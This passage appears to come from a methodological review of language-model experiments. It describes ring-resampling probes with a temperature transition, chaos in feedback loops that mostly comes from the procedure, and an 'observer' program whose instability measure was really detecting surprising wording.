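Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, used shared random numbers in this way on a different kind of loop. Tokens sat in a ring, and the model repeatedly replaced each one with a new sample based on its neighbours. Two rings started out identical except for one token. Whether that difference spread or died out depended on the temperature, with a sharp change at about 0.44.

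The change did not reflect a general property of language models. At low temperatures, the newline token took over the ring, filling 81 of 96 places in one case. Adding one start-of-text token before each prediction cut the most common token's share from 74% to 24%. Vera Zúñiga had confused effects of the set-up with properties of the models for four months, and recommends varying either the set-up or the model while holding the other fixed. In ordinary generation, an inserted error persisted in every trial because the program never resamples old tokens.

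By the same test, the chaos in Jones's loops seems to come in large part from the feedback procedure. It appeared in most of the models and, in the smallest model, with every prompt tried, including prompts consisting of a single random vector. Pushes in random directions produced chaos about as readily as a push in the philosophical direction. The model and prompt had much more effect on where the chaos occurred and what text the loop produced.

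Researchers can also measure something real but give it the wrong name. In *observer*, Malone (2026) wanted to detect when a model's writing was becoming unstable and correct it. The program reduced the network's activity to 64 numbers per token, predicted each new set from the last few, and treated a large prediction error as instability. When the error got too high, the program scaled down the activity in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B.

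The correction had no effect, because the network rescales that activity before choosing a token. Other corrections worked little better. Malone then found that the supposed instability rose at the starts of words, at punctuation and between list items. The instability measure was detecting surprising wording, which is common in good prose.

The same program did find that a small push in the last layer could change a single token and send the text in a new direction. Malone trained a classifier to predict where this would happen. It scored 0.82 on a recipe and 0.86 on a description of the water cycle, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But on the water cycle, a prediction based only on how many tokens the model had already written scored 0.80.
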